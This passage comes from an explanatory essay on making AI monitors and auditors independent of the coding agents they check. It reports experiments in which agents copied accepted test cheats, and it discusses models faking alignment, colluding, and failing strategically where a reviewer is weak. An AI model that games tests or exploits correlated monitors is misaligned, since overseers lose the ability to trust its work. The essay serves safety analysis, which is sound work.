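The company could keep rejected changes out of the agents' shared record, though Vaid left it to future research whether this stops cheating from spreading. Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, and 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted. Starting a new agent may also help. When the same conversation continued to a second problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started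 with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

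### Shared training methods

Even models from different companies may have had similar training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions.

They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- making the system safe costs more than its developers are willing to pay;
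- capabilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

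Dung and Mai judge three inexpensive techniques vulnerable to the same five conditions, all except cost and collusion. The first trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the second trains a model on an AI's ratings, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They judge the second and third, which use AI feedback, vulnerable to collusion as well.

On their analysis, a better combination would pair debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity behind a behaviour. The only condition that clearly defeats both is the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Whether developers can combine the two in practice is an open question.

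The analysis rests on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Some entries in their summary table are debatable. The table lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness may also fail in different cases. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, so their results concern how an agent and its reviewer learned to behave, not how well the reviewer checks the agent. The results still give a company a reason to ask about training methods as well as model names when it chooses a reviewer.

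### Grading an audit's independence

The company could record the results of its analysis as a grade. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes scoring an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The auditor may be a person, an AI system or both.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does it share with the agent? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
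| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | A separate firm, paid by the organisation it audits | At most a cloud service | The provider, by fabricating a record before anyone has signed it |
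| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component, and the data arrive by a separate path | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware |

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one weakness is enough to undo an audit, since even a well-paid and honest auditor can't find a fault that the evidence leaves out. If a regulator appoints an auditor that runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of its work, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the technology score can't exceed 1.

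The coding agent's reviewer would score 0 on all three questions if the agent's operators also ran the reviewer, and the reviewer used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's summary. Having the company's security team run the reviewer instead would raise only the first score, so the grade would stay at 0.

A good evidence score also doesn't guarantee complete evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the recording had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on such a record proves nobody has changed it, but part of the page may still be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished and what it left out. The coding agent's test log would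 need the same statement.

The lowest-score rule compares scores across three scales that measure different things, and there is no basis for equating a 2 for control with a 2 for technology. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model, an internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 does better in the worst case than an audit with scores of 2, 2 and 2, despite its lower grade. They recommend publishing all three scores, with the grade only as a summary.

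### What a shared part does to a panel of reviewers

To put numbers on shared technology, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow the beta-factor model. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Let γ be the probability that a shared cause makes all of them miss a fault, and q the probability that a reviewer misses it for its own reasons when there is no shared cause. The probability that all k reviewers miss the fault is

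γ + (1 − γ)q^k

For reviewers from different vendors, they set γ at 4.6%. Each reviewer's total has to come to 10%, so q is (0.10 − 0.046)/0.954, or about 5.7%. Two reviewers then both miss

0.046 + 0.954 × 0.057² ≈ 4.9%

of faults. Ten reviewers all miss about 4.6%, because the second term has almost vanished and the first hasn't changed. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. For reviewers that use the same model, Ghanem and Al-Bander set γ at 9%, so a second reviewer lowers the figure from 10% to 9.0% and further ones make practically no difference.

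These parameters are assumed rather than measured. The 4.6% comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges, which Ghanem and Al-Bander take to be equivalent to two independent votes. That implies an error correlation of about 0.44, which they apply to reviewers that miss 10% of faults. But Kohli's judges compared sentences, and even the best was wrong on 28% of the pairs. Nobody has shown that code reviewers with a much lower error rate would have the same correlation.

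Even if the correlation is right, 4.6% is the highest value of γ consistent with it. A correlation between pairs doesn't show what happens in larger groups. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their model with one in which no fault defeats every reviewer for certain, but some faults are much harder than others:

| Reviewers | All miss, with a shared cause | All miss, with varying difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
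| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The models give the same results for one or two reviewers, so a developer who has tested only pairs can't tell whether a seventh or eighth reviewer would help. Chen's finding that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5% of mathematics problems suggests that some faults get past nearly every reviewer, but it concerns a different task.

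Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare their beta with the values in IEC 61508. In their model, 46% of a reviewer's misses have a shared cause, whereas the standard's checklist gives 0.5% to 5% for programmable logic. They call the figure for AI an order of magnitude worse. However, the standard's beta concerns dangerous hardware failures, while theirs is a share of wrong judgements, inferred from a test with sentences. Design faults in software would be a closer comparison, but the standard doesn't use beta for them. The checklist's values may also be too low even for hardware, as the Norwegian maintenance records suggested.

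### Choosing a second check

The model does help to compare remedies, provided that nobody takes its percentages as forecasts. It gives these chances that a second reviewer catches a fault that the agent has missed:

| Technology score | Misses with a shared cause | Chance of catching the agent's fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 29% |
| 2 | 46% | 51% |
| 3 | 5% | 86% |

**Another model family.** Moving from the agent's own model to another vendor's raises the chance from 10% to 51%. The step from score 1 to score 2 is probably too generous, since errors in the previous section's measurements were only slightly less correlated between families than within them. Much of the gain may come from using any different model. For the coding agent, somebody can make this change in an afternoon, but it doesn't fix a truncated log or a wrong request.

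A reviewer can get evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's log or summary by rerunning the tests on its own computer. In the model, some faults, such as an operator later rewriting a log entry, leave no usable trace unless the records are tamper-evident. Without such records, changing the auditor or its AI model doesn't affect the chance of finding these faults. An external firm that used the agent's model family on tamper-evident records would find and report 9% of faults in the worst case, compared with 52% for an internal team with different technology and well-protected records. These percentages also depend on guesses about how often each team reports what it finds, but the comparison is a good reason not to pay for an outside auditor while leaving everything else shared.

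**A check that doesn't learn.** The company could write a program that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's records and blocks the change unless the software refuses the request. The program shares no training data with the agent and gives the same answer every time. It is the closest equivalent to Littlewood and Rushby's monitor that is simple enough to be perfect. However, it covers only the pages and requests its author thought of, and the author may have misread the same requirement as the agent. The model's 86% for score 3 partly reflects this limit. For faults that the fixed check doesn't cover, the figure relies on several vendors' models being nearly independent. Without that assumption, it falls back to 51%.

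A human reviewer doesn't share the agent's model, but often relies on the agent's summary and may find the same code difficult. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated its employees' approval of individual commands as weak, because employees become less careful when nearly all the commands they see are harmless. Most users also let the tool approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A reviewer who examines a few high-risk changes in depth probably adds more protection than one who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day.

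For the coding agent, the fixed check seems the best safeguard to add first, because the danger is easy to state as a rule. Having the reviewer run the tests itself comes next, since that removes several rows of the table at once. A different model is most useful for faults that no rule describes, and people's time is best used on changes to the permission system and to the reviewer itself.

### If the agent acts strategically

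The most serious objection to the whole approach is that functional safety deals with accidents, such as overvoltages, which aren't timed to exploit a monitor's weaknesses. A capable AI system with goals of its own might behave well during tests and fail only where it expects the reviewer to miss the failure. The average rate at which the system and the reviewer have failed together would then predict very little.

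Apart from hazard and risk analysis, Part 2 of the new edition of IEC 61508 sets no requirements of its own for malevolent action, and IEC refers readers to its security series, IEC 62443. IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on using the two series together. Applying only IEC 61508 to an AI agent therefore leaves out much of what is needed to address deliberate action.

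One reply is that many of the measures protect against both accidental and deliberate interference. If the agent can't write to the reviewer's rules, it can't delete them by accident or on purpose. Security engineers already assume an intelligent opponent, and a company can treat its own agent as an untrusted user with as few permissions as possible.

Another reply is to assume the worst case instead of using averages. A cautious assessor applying Littlewood and Rushby's bound, p_A × p_B, to a strategic agent would assume that the agent always fails and set p_A to 1. The bound is then p_B, the chance that the simple monitor has any fault. If that chance is 1%, the assessor can claim 99% confidence that the pair is safe however the agent behaves, but can no longer count the agent's good record as evidence of safety. The argument holds only if the agent can't alter or bypass the monitor, and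 it doesn't help with a learned reviewer, which nobody could plausibly call perfect.

This leaves a gap for faults that only a learned reviewer can catch, which Anthropic tries to fill with evidence about how its models behave. The company had seen no major, safety-relevant difference between how its earlier models behaved in testing and in real use, and it argues that deceptive models would probably have shown one. It concedes that this evidence alone doesn't rule out models that consistently evade detection, though it considers them unlikely. The argument also applies less well to each new model that is much more capable than the last.

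Dependent failure analysis is still worth doing, because agents make ordinary mistakes whether or not they ever act strategically. But a company shouldn't quote a joint failure rate measured on honest mistakes as the risk of sabotage.

### A weak independent monitor or a capable correlated one

Choosing an independent monitor can also sacrifice too much accuracy. Suppose a company has to choose between another vendor's large model, which misses 10% of all faults but 49% of the agent's, and a small, fully independent monitor, which misses 60% of all faults. Because the small monitor is independent, it also misses 60% of the agent's faults. The large model is the better choice despite its correlated errors. The small monitor would be better only if it missed fewer than 49% of faults.

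Even the weak monitor catches four times as many of the agent's faults as a second copy of the agent's own model, which catches only 10% of them in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. The choice therefore depends on the share of the agent's faults that each candidate catches, which the company can measure directly, and not on accuracy or independence alone.

It can also use both. If the agent and the large model miss the same 4.9% of faults, and the small monitor independently misses 60% of those, 2.9% get through. Using both also produces more false alarms. If the small monitor wrongly interrupts a fifth of safe changes, engineers might start to ignore it. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves out false findings, so it always favours more checking. They also warn that a badly designed audit can get a high grade and still provide only "well-attested irrelevance".

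### What developers and the law require

Anthropic, for example, argues in its report that its supervision is adequate. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security weaknesses and differences between a change's stated purpose and its real effect. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that fixed security rules hold, such as a ban on communication between two particular computers. Another Claude model supervises some of what employees' coding agents do.

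When Anthropic wrote the report, it used Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model under assessment, to review code changes. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this reviewer on its own could score at most 1 for technology and 1 for control. The people and the fixed tests are important to the argument because they are more independent of the agent. Anthropic says that the report's conclusions might no longer hold if models did nearly all the work in a critical safety or security function and no human expert routinely reviewed it in depth.

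Anthropic used Claude models to run and score its alignment tests. It trusts those models mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and partly because Opus 4.5 has behaved well in use. This is relevant evidence of quality, but it doesn't measure how often the older model misses the newer one's faults, which a claim of independence would require.

The supervisor of the coding agents raises about 10,000 alarms a week, so a second Claude model removes common false positives before further analysis. This saves a great deal of work, but the second model can't catch dangerous actions that the first one misses, and it can let others through by discarding real alarms.

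OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some models that the company uses only internally, where there is a risk they could circumvent oversight. It draws on risk management standards including ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify this management. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the companion standard requires those bodies to be impartial but does not address shared technology or who could alter the evidence.

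European law doesn't explicitly require a monitor to be independent in the engineering sense either. The AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and permits developers to make them robust through redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Article 15 doesn't require redundancy, however, or specify whether redundant parts may share a cause of failure.

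Two other provisions of the article come closer to the problems in this section. For systems that continue to learn in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such feedback resembles the spread of failures through a shared record, though Vaid's agents had fixed models and so might fall outside the rule. The article also requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses, but that phrase doesn't obviously include the AI system itself.

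A regulator could still read the duty to be "as resilient as possible" as requiring an analysis of shared causes, and a company that relies on redundancy would have trouble defending its design without one. But a coding agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system under the Act. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. They add that the Act's separate rule on automatic logs doesn't require tamper-evident records.

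Britain's AI Risk Management Toolkit, which the government published in September 2026 for public bodies, recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team". It doesn't specify how independent they must be. A public body could follow that advice by using a separate team whose testing tool runs on the same model as the system under test.
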